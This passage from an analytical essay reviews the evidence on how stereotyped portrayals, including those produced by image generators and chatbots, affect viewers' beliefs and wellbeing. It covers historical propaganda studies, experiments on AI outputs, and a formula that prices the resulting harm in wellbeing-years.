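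Murphy's argument is partly convincing. She separates experiential from pragmatic representational harm, and failing to find pragmatic harm is little evidence against experiential harm. She cites nine studies she co-wrote, with more than 8,500 participants, in which nearly every kind of group reported such concerns in some situations. That result shows how common the concerns are, but an estimate of harm also requires measuring how much a particular portrayal adds to them.

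The defence explains the failed replications less well. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the work of Stoevenbelt and colleagues, argues that supporters should specify in advance when the effect ought to appear. Otherwise they can always blame the conditions after a failure. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories, may provide a better test of Murphy's point about race. Its plan, *PSA005*, is to recruit about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites and try three ways of increasing the threat and three ways of reducing it.

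### Pictures of occupations

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to the subject of image generators, though it examines ordinary search results. The researchers first collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "carpenter" and "neighbour", and had 6,392 people label the gender of the faces. For comparison, they measured how closely each category is associated with male and female words in a huge collection of news articles.

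Both measures run from −1 (entirely female) to 1 (entirely male). The images averaged 0.14 and the text 0.03, and images were also more extreme than text for categories that lean female. Text can mention a doctor without indicating gender, which a photograph usually can't do. For 685 occupations, the researchers also compared the images with US workforce data. The images averaged 0.15 and the workforce 0.08, so men made up about 57.5% of the people shown and 54% of the people employed. This distortion is much smaller than those found in many audits of generative models.

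They then tested how such pictures affect people. In a nationally representative sample of 423 Americans, each person searched for descriptions of 22 occupations, drawn from a list of 54 in science, technology and the arts. One group uploaded an image for each occupation, another uploaded text from Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants moved a slider to show which gender they most associated with the occupation.

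People who had searched for images gave more strongly gendered answers than the other two groups, by an average of 0.06, or 3% of the slider's length. The text group and the control group gave practically identical answers. The gap was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which the text group rated at −0.32 and the image group at −0.62. The groups' uploads had differed by 0.42, seven times as much as their later answers, so most of the skew in the pictures didn't carry over into the answers.

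The result is trustworthy because the researchers registered the experiment in advance and it replicated an earlier one of theirs. But it compares images with text, not skewed images with balanced ones. It also measures the strength of an association, which isn't the same as an error or a prejudice. Someone who concludes that most carpenters are men has learned something true, although that might still discourage a girl considering carpentry.

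The evidence on how long the effect lasted comes from a different measure, an implicit association test, which records how much faster people pair men with science and women with the arts than the reverse. Participants took it immediately after the searches and again three days later. After three days, only the image group still showed a significantly stronger bias than the control group. But even immediately after the searches, the image group's score was not significantly higher than the text group's. Guilbeault and colleagues call their implicit results "suggestive" because the scores were less stable across their experiments than the slider ratings. Psychologists also disagree about what such scores mean for behaviour. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), a joint project by researchers on opposing sides, notes that meta-analyses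 give differing estimates of how well such scores predict discrimination. Three days is therefore a reasonable but uncertain guess at t for a half-conscious association after 22 deliberate searches.

### Favourable portrayals

There is fairly good evidence that media portrayals can reduce prejudice as well as increase it. In the meta-analysis of mediated contact, positive encounters reduced prejudice, with a correlation of −0.23, and their effect did not differ significantly in strength from that of negative encounters. The positive encounters worked partly by reducing anxiety about the other group and increasing empathy with it. The 2026 meta-analysis on ethnic minorities, however, found smaller effects for positive coverage than for negative.

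There is also better evidence of lasting effects for favourable contact than for most negative portrayals. *Can we really reduce ethnic prejudice outside the lab?* pools evaluations of real-world programmes that brought ethnic groups together, face to face or indirectly, such as through virtual contact. Attitudes improved in 123 comparisons made soon after the programmes ended, and the improvement persisted in 25 comparisons made at least a month later. These programmes were designed to change attitudes, so a chance encounter with a pleasant character in a story is unlikely to do as much.

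In one of the best field experiments, *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) had some communities in Rwanda listen for a year to a radio soap opera about reconciliation while others listened to one about health. The reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it changed some of their behaviour and what they thought their neighbours considered acceptable, for example about marriage between groups. A study that measured only personal beliefs would have missed most of these effects.

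These findings affect how we should count the harm from models. Leaving a group out of stories and pictures does harm even if nothing insulting appears, because readers lose favourable encounters they might have had with its members. An estimate that adds up the bad outputs and ignores the good ones will be too high. For example, GPT Image 2's nearly balanced pictures of people programming together may undo some of the damage from its all-male pictures of people programming alone.

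### Radio and film that vilified

All of the effects so far are small or brief. Economists have found much larger effects from media intended to make people hate a group.

In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the murder of at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. The radio station RTLM called Tutsi cockroaches and urged its listeners to kill them. The effect of the broadcasts is hard to isolate, because extremists might have been more likely to live where the station was easy to hear. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott solved this problem by using differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills. A hill between a village and a transmitter blocks the signal, so two otherwise similar villages a few miles apart could have very different reception. He calculated reception from the terrain and compared it with the number of people later prosecuted for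 genocide in each village.

He estimated that the station was responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence. The broadcasts also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and these spillovers caused more militia violence than the direct effect on listeners did.

Ten per cent of a genocide is an enormous harm, but it also means the other 90% would have happened without the station. Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed perpetrators, argued in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007) that RTLM was not a primary cause and that its broadcasts mattered only in the context of war and organised killing. The two accounts are compatible if the radio mainly helped armed men recruit others.

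Desmond Ang's *The Birth of a Nation* (2023) studied the effects of D. W. Griffith's 1915 film of the same name, which portrayed the Ku Klux Klan as heroes who protected white women from Black men. The film toured the United States for about five years, so Ang could compare the months before and after it reached each county. Lynchings and race riots rose about fivefold in the month after it arrived, from a very low base. Promoters might have chosen towns that were already sympathetic, so to study the longer term Ang used the location of theatres built before the film existed to predict where it would be shown. He found that the film increased support for the Klan in the 1920s. Counties on the tour still had more hate groups and hate crimes a century later, but this result deserves more caution because so many other things happened in that time.

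The effect of a media message depends partly on its audience. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* that Nazi radio made people more antisemitic in places with a long history of antisemitism, but less antisemitic in places where antisemitism had historically been weak.

These studies use credible methods and measure behavior rather than self-reports. They show the upper end of the effects a portrayal can have, and it would be wrong to scale them down to ordinary stereotyping. RTLM had an armed movement behind it, and the Klan re-formed in 1915 and used the film. Neither effect came from an unintended skew. A picture of a male programmer contains no call to action and has no militia behind it, so a thousandth of RTLM's effect would be a meaningless estimate of the picture's effect. Grok's antisemitic posts are closer in content, but they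 were brief and widely condemned. Mass violence also belongs with catastrophic harms, which need separate treatment.

### What carries over to generative models

The immediate effects probably carry over best to generative AI, because a viewer who doesn't know where a picture came from has no reason to react differently if a model generated it. Guilbeault and colleagues warn that image generators may intensify the spread of bias, partly because developers train them on the kind of online pictures the team studied. Dixon, in *Understanding How the Internet and Social Media Accelerate Racial Stereotyping*, makes a related argument about the move from broadcast news to online media. But several differences could make the older figures too high or too low, and only experiments on model outputs can settle whether they do.

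Unlike a broadcast, a model usually answers one person at a time. A broadcast has much of its influence because people know that their neighbours heard it too. The spillovers in Rwanda and the changed norms in Paluck's experiment both depended on that kind of social contact, which a private answer from a chatbot lacks unless the user passes it on. But personal delivery may have its own power, because a chatbot, unlike a television programme, can adapt to what a user already seems to believe, and the German results suggest that propaganda works best on people already inclined to accept it.

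If GPT Image 2 keeps drawing lone programmers as men, thousands of teachers who separately ask for a picture of one will still get nearly the same image. That is quite close to Gerbner's idea of a medium through which everyone gets the same story.

The amount of exposure is harder to compare. Cultivation effects, if they exist, come from thousands of hours of viewing, and generated pictures and stories are still a small part of what most people see. That share could grow quickly, because people who never use an image generator will see its output in advertisements, textbooks and slides. Hermann and colleagues' correlation might eventually apply to a world where most pictures are synthetic, but it would still describe people's total viewing rather than any one company's product.

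Viewers may also trust the source more. People know that an advertiser wants to sell them something and that a politician wants their vote, so they can discount what they see. A generated picture has no obvious author with an opinion, and a user may take it as a neutral summary of what programmers look like. That would increase e, but we can't estimate by how much from the media research. In the 2026 meta-analysis on ethnic minorities, the tone of a message was related to people's attitudes when the evaluation came from a member of an ethnic out-group, but not when it came from a member of the audience's own group. A chatbot belongs to neither group, and it is unclear which it resembles more.

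Appel and Weber expected weaker threat from the media because an advertisement is separate from the test. That reasoning does not apply to an AI tutor that sets and marks a student's exercises and also writes word problems in which Maria always needs help. The replications give some reassurance, since even threatening instructions from the people running a test had no measurable effect on women's scores. However, those experiments lasted one session, and a student may work with the same tutor for years.

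## What happens to people who see model outputs

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on AI outputs than on television, and most of the AI experiments last a single session. But they do test whether a portrayal that upsets people also changes anyone's beliefs, a question the older research mostly did not address. An experiment can find experiential harm without pragmatic harm, or the reverse.

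### Errors that upset people without changing their minds

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) named and measured these two harms in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*. Their material came from object recognition, not from a generative model. For example, when someone searches the photo album on their phone for "oven", object recognition software sometimes returns a photo of a woman that contains no oven.

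The researchers first asked 80 people whether everyday objects were stereotypically linked to men, women or neither. Only 13 of the 80 objects struck more than half of the raters as stereotypes, including handbags and wine glasses for women and ties and trucks for men. Nobody saw a stereotype in 18 of the objects, including the keyboard, although machine learning researchers had earlier cited a model that wrongly found keyboards in photos of men as an example of stereotyping. People who agreed about an object often had different reasons. Some explained the link between women and cats by mentioning the "cat lady", and others mentioned the word "cougar".

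An audit that counts every gender difference in a model's outputs will therefore include some that few viewers would recognise as stereotypes. Those differences might still affect beliefs, but they are unlikely to insult anyone.

To test for pragmatic harm, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 600 people to one of three search pages and asked them to imagine that the page came from their own phone. Each page had eight photos, five of them correct and three of them mistakes. On the first page, the search word was "oven" and the mistaken photos showed women. On the second, they showed men. The third page had the same photos as the first, but the search word was "bowl", which no rater had linked to either sex. (Another version used hair dryers and toothbrushes.)

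Participants described the page in a few sentences and then wrote tags and captions for other pictures, a job that online workers often do for AI developers. They then looked at the page again and answered questions about who uses ovens, who tends to run the home, how warm and competent women are, and how they felt about women. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no measure differed significantly between the groups.

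That result makes a large immediate effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. With about 200 people per page, the experiment had roughly an even chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, which is about the size of the association with heavy television viewing. The correction lowered that chance. Wang and colleagues suspect that such effects are too diffuse and slow for a survey experiment to detect.

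The results for experiential harm were clearer. In a separate experiment, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). Women rated errors that fitted a stereotype 1.06 points higher than neutral errors. Men rated them only 0.18 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. When 300 other people rated a wider range of errors by how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt, the gap was 0.67 points for women and 0.33 for men.

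A gap of about one point is noticeable but modest, and the method may have enlarged it. Each participant rated several kinds of error, which encourages comparison, and the question suggested that an error might be harmful. Someone looking for a holiday photo may never notice that the mistaken results all show women. Wang and colleagues compare the participants' situation to reading about such errors in the news or hearing about them from a friend. The ratings therefore show how women feel once they are aware of the pattern. Estimating total harm also requires the share of viewers who become aware of it.

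Men objected more to errors that broke a stereotype, such as the software wrongly finding lipstick on a man, than to errors that fitted one, such as wrongly finding it on a woman. They reacted this way mostly to errors about things that people wear. For those items, women reacted the same way, but less strongly. With other objects, such as trucks and wine glasses, women minded the stereotypical errors more and men rated both kinds about the same. Across all the objects, women rated errors that fitted a stereotype 0.25 points worse than errors that broke one, and men rated them 0.34 points better, so the two differences nearly cancelled out.

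This makes it hard to add up distress. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't always take such ratings at face value, and would give less weight to discomfort that comes from transphobia or a feeling that manhood is under threat. That is hard to justify on a strict effects view, since the discomfort is just as unpleasant for the person who feels it. It is easier to justify on the standing view, because software that mistakenly detects lipstick on a man doesn't treat men as less than equal. The choice of how to weight the ratings affects the total. If every rating counts equally, replacing stereotypical errors with the opposite errors would help women and hurt men by about the same amount.

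### Portraits that shift people's estimates

Experiments have found that seeing generated portraits can change people's beliefs. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) used Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 image model that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers also built modified versions that draw a wider range of people. In each of four experiments, American participants looked at six generated portraits, answered simple questions about each face and then estimated a percentage. For example, some saw six male accountants, others saw three men and three women, and all then estimated the share of American accountants who are men. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any portraits.

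In the other experiments, participants estimated how many people in a profession are white, how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. Compared with people who saw no pictures, those who saw the varied portraits gave less stereotyped estimates on all four questions, and those who saw the skewed portraits gave more stereotyped estimates on all but the one about race. Seeing six white faces made no significant difference to that estimate, perhaps because participants already assumed that most chefs, dietitians and journalists were white.

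So a handful of pictures can shift a belief, at least for the minute or two before people are asked about it. It is less certain that the shift is harmful. AlDahoul and colleagues treat a lower estimate as less biased, whatever the true percentage is. But in the varied set of pictures for the question about race, one person in six was white, while white people make up more than half of American workers. Someone who learned from those pictures could end up with a less accurate estimate.

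The comparison with people who saw no pictures also doesn't account for the stock photograph a lecturer might otherwise have used. Comparing the skewed portraits with the varied ones is more useful to a developer, who can choose which kind the model draws.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether generated pictures affect judgements about real faces. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a financial manager, it drew a white man 85% of the time. In the United States, men of all races hold only about 44% of these jobs. In each of 100 rounds, participants looked at photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw the generated managers, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated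 the first task.

Participants chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by about seven percentage points (d = 0.46), with a confidence interval from 1 to 13 points. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave a similar result, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

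A seven-point change is large for such brief exposure, but the conditions were about the most favourable for producing one. Participants had just seen a long run of pictures of financial managers and then had to guess, from faces alone, who looked like one. The result may not apply to someone who sees a single generated banker in an advertisement and meets a real one a week later.

### Systems that give biased advice

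Most of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, which had 1,401 participants in all, used simpler tasks that allowed more precise measurement. In one, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was more happy or more sad on the whole. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

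The network enlarged the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When a network can't find a reliable pattern, it can still improve its score by favouring whichever answer is slightly more common. In an extreme test, the researchers assigned the labels at random but made 53% of them "more sad", and the network classified every set as sad. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same bias, it reproduced the bias without enlarging it.

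Fifty new people then did the task with the biased network, seeing its answer after giving each of their own. They started with no overall bias, choosing "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, they chose it 61% of the time in their first answers, before seeing the network's. People who saw other people's answers instead did not shift this way. Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, in which people's slight bias enters a system, the system enlarges it, and its users become more biased.

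The experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect. Sad faces aren't a social group, and participants had little reason to hold firm opinions about them. The network also learned only from these 5,000 answers, whereas a commercial model learns from an enormous mixture of material, and developers then train it further to try to correct some of its biases.

In one of these experiments, 120 people did a task about moving dots with an accurate algorithm, a biased one and an erratic one. They believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. Users who say that a model's stereotypes don't affect them may therefore be wrong, which matters for how researchers measure influence. The accurate algorithm also made people more accurate, so the same process can reduce bias if the system is unbiased.

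*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design to study gender stereotypes. In four experiments, 782 people chose character traits to match photographs of strangers, first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI system. Other people had already rated how strongly each trait is associated with men or women. In the first two experiments, the advice was a pair of highlighted words chosen by the researchers. In the other two, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now many generations old, wrote a short character sketch based on traits the researchers supplied.

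Even without advice, participants chose more "feminine" traits for women and more "masculine" ones for men. Stereotypical advice widened this gap. Advice that went against the stereotype reversed it, so participants chose more "masculine" traits for women than for men. Neutral sketches removed the bias completely when GPT-3.5 had to keep to the supplied words, but not when it could rephrase them.

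Stereotypical advice also had more influence than counter-stereotypical advice. In the second experiment, the gap in participants' choices was 46% as large as the gap in the advice when the advice was stereotypical, but only 29% as large when it was counter-stereotypical. With GPT-3.5's sketches, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Participants followed advice to describe women in "masculine" terms as readily as advice to describe them in "feminine" ones, but they were more reluctant to describe men in "feminine" terms. This fits the reaction to lipstick on men in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

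These effects are large, but the advice stayed on the screen while people chose. A participant with no opinion about a stranger's face could click on the suggested words. Allan and colleagues therefore measured how far people follow biased advice, and they didn't test how the same people would judge the next stranger without it. They also chose strongly gendered words on purpose, so the advice was more one-sided than a user would normally get. The results are most relevant to products that describe or recommend people, where a user might make a decision with the model's text in view.

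### Why the results differ

Wang and colleagues found no change in beliefs, whereas the other three teams found that people's estimates or choices changed. This is partly because participants saw different things. On Wang and colleagues' search pages, every photo had a label showing whether the object was really there. Participants could see that the software had made a mistake about the woman, so they had little reason to change their beliefs about women. The six portraits of male accountants had no such labels, and a viewer could reasonably take them as a sample of accountants.

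The studies also measured different outcomes. AlDahoul and colleagues asked participants to estimate the share of men just after they had seen six men. Most of Wang and colleagues' questions were about broader matters, such as women's competence, on which people have had a lifetime to form a view. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also asked who uses ovens and found no effect there either.

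It may also be easier to create a stereotype than to strengthen an old one. Wang and colleagues point to earlier research in which biased search results did affect beliefs, but those beliefs were about obscure occupations such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Few people have any idea which sex dominates those jobs, while most people already know the stereotype that associates women with ovens.

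Repetition probably matters in Glickman and Sharot's experiments, since the bias in the faces task grew from one block of trials to the next. Repetition doesn't explain AlDahoul and colleagues' results, because their participants saw only six pictures.

The most likely explanation is that people easily pick up narrow impressions from pictures, such as how many accountants are men, without thinking any less of women. If so, a change in their estimates is weak evidence of prejudice. It could still do harm, for example if a girl comes to think that most accountants are men and concludes that she wouldn't belong in accountancy. None of these teams tested for this kind of harm, though Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which gender-biased image search results reduced people's sense of belonging.

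### Whether it helps to know that a picture is AI-made

Many proposals for reducing the harms of generated media involve labeling it. AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that the portraits were AI-generated and others that they were an artist's work. The label did not significantly change participants' estimates, whether the portraits were skewed or varied.

In Glickman and Sharot's faces task, an AI label made participants more susceptible to the network's answers. When the network disagreed with them, participants who knew they were working with an AI changed their answer 33% of the time, compared with 17% for those who believed the same answers came from a person. The results are compatible, because people may think a computer is better than they are at averaging 12 faces at a glance but have no reason to think it knows more than an artist about accountants.

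A label that gives only the source omits the important fact that the set of pictures is skewed. In *GLEaN* (2026), a study of ways to explain image models' biases to the public, participants learned that a model gave people in white-collar jobs lighter skin. Afterwards they were much less inclined to believe that AI treats groups equally (d = −0.62), and they trusted AI outputs less. Lower trust is harmful if it makes people ignore good information, but here it was a reasonable response to the evidence. A change in their general opinion of AI doesn't show whether the next skewed picture they see will affect them less, especially since people underestimate how much a biased system influences them.

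### Reports from the people portrayed

Apart from the women in Wang and colleagues' studies, most of these participants did not belong to the group portrayed, so claims about how portrayals affect that group often depend on inference. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (Vassel, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) examined the 150,000 classroom stories from the audit in which Maria keeps struggling at school, and argued that such stories could damage students' wellbeing and sense of belonging. Of these stories, 47 mentioned Native Americans, and more than three-quarters of those 47 treated Native Americans as a historical topic rather than as living people.

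No students took part in the study by Vassel and colleagues, who deliberately chose the most egregious stories to discuss. Their argument for harm relies partly on older experiments, such as one in which women preferred the arts to maths after briefly seeing "feminine" words. Large replications have cast doubt on closely related findings about stereotype threat. It is still plausible that reading many such stories could harm a child, but this is a hypothesis, and the researchers call for empirical research on these effects.

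Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured such effects directly. They recruited 20 South Koreans who had studied at regional universities, whom employers and even potential marriage partners often regard as inferior to graduates of universities in Seoul. Participants filled in psychological questionnaires before and after testing language models for prejudice against people like them. The researchers found harmful psychological effects, including stress and negative thoughts about belonging to the group.

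This evidence comes from only 20 people, with no comparison group. Any demanding session of two hours or more might leave people stressed, and these participants were looking for offensive outputs, which ordinary users mostly aren't. On the other hand, Kim and colleagues had excluded applicants with signs of trauma, who might have reacted more strongly. Participants also said the work gave them a sense of agency, because as testers they were helping to protect others. A student who comes across the same text by accident wouldn't have that benefit.

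A much larger study, *Comparing Images of Depression in Mass Media and AI-Generated Pictures* (Saladie, Llorente and colleagues, 2026), held discussion groups with 15 people in Spain and then surveyed 390 people with a diagnosis of depression and 402 young people without one. Each respondent looked at 15 pictures from newspapers and 15 from image generators, and chose up to five in answer to questions such as which were most realistic or most stereotyped. Only some respondents knew which pictures were AI-generated. The generated pictures came from 2023 tools, including DALL-E 2 and early versions of Stable Diffusion, prompted with the single word "depression". Most showed someone sitting with their head bowed, often holding their knees.

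The researchers conclude that people saw the AI pictures as more stereotypical and stigmatising, but the counts are less clear-cut. Among people with depression who didn't know the source, AI pictures received 62% of the choices on negative questions, such as which pictures were most stigmatising, but also 56% on positive questions, such as which were most appropriate. Respondents could pick only a few pictures, so a striking one may have attracted votes on both kinds of question. For example, a hunched figure may seem both true to the experience of depression and clichéd.

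Respondents with depression who knew the source chose AI pictures less often on every kind of question. They gave AI pictures 35% of the positive choices and 44% of the negative ones, so even when picking out stereotypes, they chose newspaper pictures more often. In both groups, AI pictures' share of the negative choices was five to nine percentage points higher than their share of the positive ones. That is a real but small disadvantage against ordinary press photography, so the alternative to a generated picture may be nearly as bad. The survey collected opinions about the pictures and didn't measure how they made anyone feel. When Saladie and colleagues asked what would improve matters, the most popular answer was to remember that depression has many degrees and that no single image can represent them all.

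People may also prefer a stereotype because they recognise it. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 users about pictures from DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core, which are a year or two older than today's products. Before seeing each set, participants described or sketched what they expected from a prompt such as "a photo of a French person". The researchers also rewrote the prompts to reduce stereotypes, but participants often found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they had imagined. The rewritten prompts also tended to produce more generic people, with fewer details that matched the request.

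The interviews are too few to show how common this preference is, but they suggest that user satisfaction is a poor measure of harm. If a developer trains a model on users' picture preferences, the users' expectations could bring the stereotypes back. The preference also complicates the idea of experiential harm, since a portrayal that one viewer finds demeaning may satisfy another.

### Behaviour, time and place

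Evidence about how people treat each other after seeing a model's outputs is the hardest to obtain. The behaviour in Wang and colleagues' study was tagging and captioning pictures. Alvero and colleagues, who audited the attractiveness of generated faces, came closer to a real decision with a hiring simulation in which 570 American adults evaluated applicants for a customer service job. Everyone first rated the same four candidates. Then some participants saw candidates with ordinary photographs, some with retouched photographs, and some with AI-generated faces that other people had rated as highly attractive. Finally, everyone rated an identical set of candidates with photographs of real people.

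Participants who had seen the AI faces rated these last candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, and recommended fewer of them for an interview. The retouched photographs had no such effect. The experiment was preregistered and randomized, so it is good evidence that generated faces can change how people treat real applicants, at least when the faces are chosen for their looks.

This harm differs from stereotyping because it affects anyone who looks ordinary next to a generated face. It is also hard to link to lost jobs, because an employer who becomes a little less impressed by every applicant still hires someone. The more serious possibility is that employers compare real photographs with AI-enhanced ones, and applicants who used real ones lose out.

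Almost nothing is known about how long any of these effects last. Glickman and Sharot say it is an open question whether the bias they found persists, and the other teams also measured effects during or soon after exposure. The closest evidence is the three-day follow-up in the research on Google images, which used a less reliable measure. The duration of an effect, t, can change an estimate of total harm by a factor of thousands. Researchers could measure it by extending existing experiments to contact the same participants again after a week and a month, although many would drop out and the rest would have seen plenty of other pictures in the meantime.

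Long exposure is harder to study. Someone who uses a chatbot daily for years may see thousands of slightly skewed outputs, and a laboratory can't reproduce that. An AI company could come close by randomly giving some users a version of its model that draws a wider range of people, then surveying both groups months later. The company would need users' consent and might find the results unwelcome, but it already has the users and the records of what they saw.

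Finally, nearly all participants lived in rich countries or took part in English, and most of the experiments concerned gender. In one of Allan and colleagues' experiments, about two-thirds of participants came from countries where English isn't the main language, but they judged the faces of young white adults. AlDahoul and colleagues measured Americans' beliefs about Middle Eastern women, but did not ask Middle Eastern women about the pictures. The effects could be larger where people have fewer local pictures and stories to compare with a model's depictions of them, or smaller where people use these models less. The existing experiments can't distinguish between those possibilities.

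## One estimate built from the evidence

Auditors and experimenters have measured some of the numbers needed to estimate the total harm, but the rest have to be guessed. Any total is therefore an illustration of how the evidence fits together rather than a finding. An estimate is still useful because it shows which guesses matter.

### The formula

The simple formula for total harm combined every effect of a portrayal in a single number, e. A fuller version separates the distress of the people portrayed from changes in what viewers believe:

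H = N × p × v × (a × d + e × t × k)

- N is the number of outputs of the relevant kind that people generate in a year.
- p is the share of those outputs that carry the harmful portrayal.
- v is the average number of people who see each output.
- a is the share of viewers who belong to the portrayed group and find the portrayal upsetting.
- d is the distress of each of those viewers, in wellbeing-years.
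- e is the average shift in viewers' beliefs after one harmful output, in standard deviations.
- t is how long the shift lasts, in years.
- k is the number of wellbeing-years the group loses, through the way people treat its members, for each year that one person's belief is a standard deviation more stereotyped.

N × v is the number of viewings, or V in the simpler formula. Inside the brackets, a × d is the experiential harm of one viewing and e × t × k is the pragmatic harm.

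The strangest of these quantities is k. Suppose everyone in a country came to hold beliefs about women that were one standard deviation more stereotyped, and the average woman lost 0.1 points of life satisfaction as a result. Since women are half the population, k, the loss for each person whose beliefs shifted, would be 0.05 points.

### The wellbeing-year and its price

A wellbeing-year is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, and it can be used to compare effects that have no market price. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, in its *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance*. Shorter effects are scaled in proportion, so losing one point for six months counts as half a wellbeing-year lost.

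Officials based the lower end of the range on the value the government already gave to a year of healthy life. They based the upper end on research into what people would pay for greater life satisfaction, according to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*. HM Treasury's revised manual for government economists, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), keeps the unit and refers readers to the older guidance for its monetary value.

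One point is a large change in life satisfaction. A study for the water company Anglian Water found that sewage flooding inside a home lowered life satisfaction by about half a point, and HM Treasury uses that study as a worked example.

The guidance also warns against using the method on small events. It expresses less confidence in estimates for marginal changes, such as extra trips to the cinema, and "almost no confidence" in very small trials of trivial interventions. It recommends no standard way to price momentary feelings. By those standards, an estimate for the effect of seeing one picture would not be good enough to support a government decision.

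### What discrimination does to wellbeing

*The consequences of perceived discrimination for psychological well-being* (2014) pooled 328 results from about 144,000 people and found a correlation of −0.23 between perceived discrimination and psychological wellbeing. The correlation was −0.15 in studies that followed people over time and accounted for their initial wellbeing. A 2015 meta-analysis on racism, summarised in *Understanding how discrimination can affect health*, found a correlation of −0.13 with positive outcomes such as life satisfaction and self-esteem.

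If the standard deviation of life satisfaction is about two points, a correlation of −0.13 means that the half of people who perceive more discrimination are about half a point less satisfied than the rest, which is roughly as bad as the effect of the sewage.

The correlation reflects people's experience over long periods, including lost jobs, insults from people they know and bad treatment by officials, so the estimate shouldn't subtract half a point for everyone who sees a stereotyped picture. Part of the correlation may also exist because unhappy people notice or remember more slights. *Disability discrimination and well-being in the United Kingdom* reports that people who perceived disability discrimination had more than five times the odds of a depression diagnosis, but depression can be the disability that others react to.

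Experiments can test whether discrimination causes worse mental health. *The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health* (Emmer, Dorn and Mata, 2024) pooled 73 studies that randomly assigned 12,097 participants to an experience of discrimination or to a control group. Some participants were treated unfairly, some recalled an incident from their own lives, and others read about or watched discrimination against their group. Mental health was 0.30 standard deviations worse after these experiences than in the control groups. The effect was 0.25 for single events and 0.55 when the material presented discrimination as pervasive.

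Of these experiences, reading or watching is the closest to seeing a model's output. Such second-hand experiences had an effect of 0.42 in studies that compared a single discriminatory event with a neutral or otherwise stressful one. This is surprisingly high, since the effect of direct unfair treatment in the same comparison was only 0.16 and could have been due to chance.

There are three reasons not to put 0.42 straight into the formula. First, researchers took all the measurements immediately after the discrimination, so we can't tell from them how long the effect lasts. Second, the effect was concentrated in distress (0.41) and anger (0.66), while the effect on positive outcomes, including life satisfaction, was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Third, Emmer and colleagues excluded experiments in which a check found that participants hadn't noticed the discrimination. That makes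 sense for studying how discrimination affects people who perceive it, but many people who see a skewed picture don't notice anything wrong. On the other hand, Emmer and colleagues think their figures are probably conservative, because ethical limits keep laboratory discrimination mild.

A rough calculation gives another estimate of the harm from a single incident. Emmer and colleagues cite research in which Black American adolescents reported more than five instances of racial discrimination a day, or about 1,800 a year. Spreading half a point over 1,800 incidents gives 0.00027 wellbeing-years each, equivalent to losing one point for a little over two hours. The two figures come from different groups of people, so this is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

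### Skewed pictures of people at work

The steady case covers the pictures of people at work that AI generates worldwide in a year. A picture counts as harmful if it shows a man where a woman would have appeared had the pictures matched the workforce's gender mix.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, pictures a year | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | Assumed |
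| p, harmful share | 5% | 20% | 50% | Measured, but on auditors' prompts |
| v, viewers per picture | 1 | 3 | 10 | Assumed |
| a, share of viewers upset | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | Assumed |
| d, distress of each | 0.2 points for 1 minute | 0.4 points for 10 minutes | 0.8 points for 1 hour | Strength adapted from experiments, time assumed |
| e, shift in belief | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Assumed, with a limit from television research |
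| t, duration of the shift | 1 hour | 3 days | 1 year | One weak measurement at 3 days, otherwise assumed |
| k, loss through treatment | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Assumed, with a limit from discrimination research |

The audits give very different values for p, from no amplification in *BAFIS* to shortfalls of about 20 percentage points for programmers and 57 for teachers in Gupta and Brown's pictures. The middle value of a is based on the assumption that half of viewers are women and that one woman in a hundred notices the skew and minds it. The high value of d is based on the generous assumption that the effect on distress in Emmer and colleagues' experiments equals the drop in life satisfaction.

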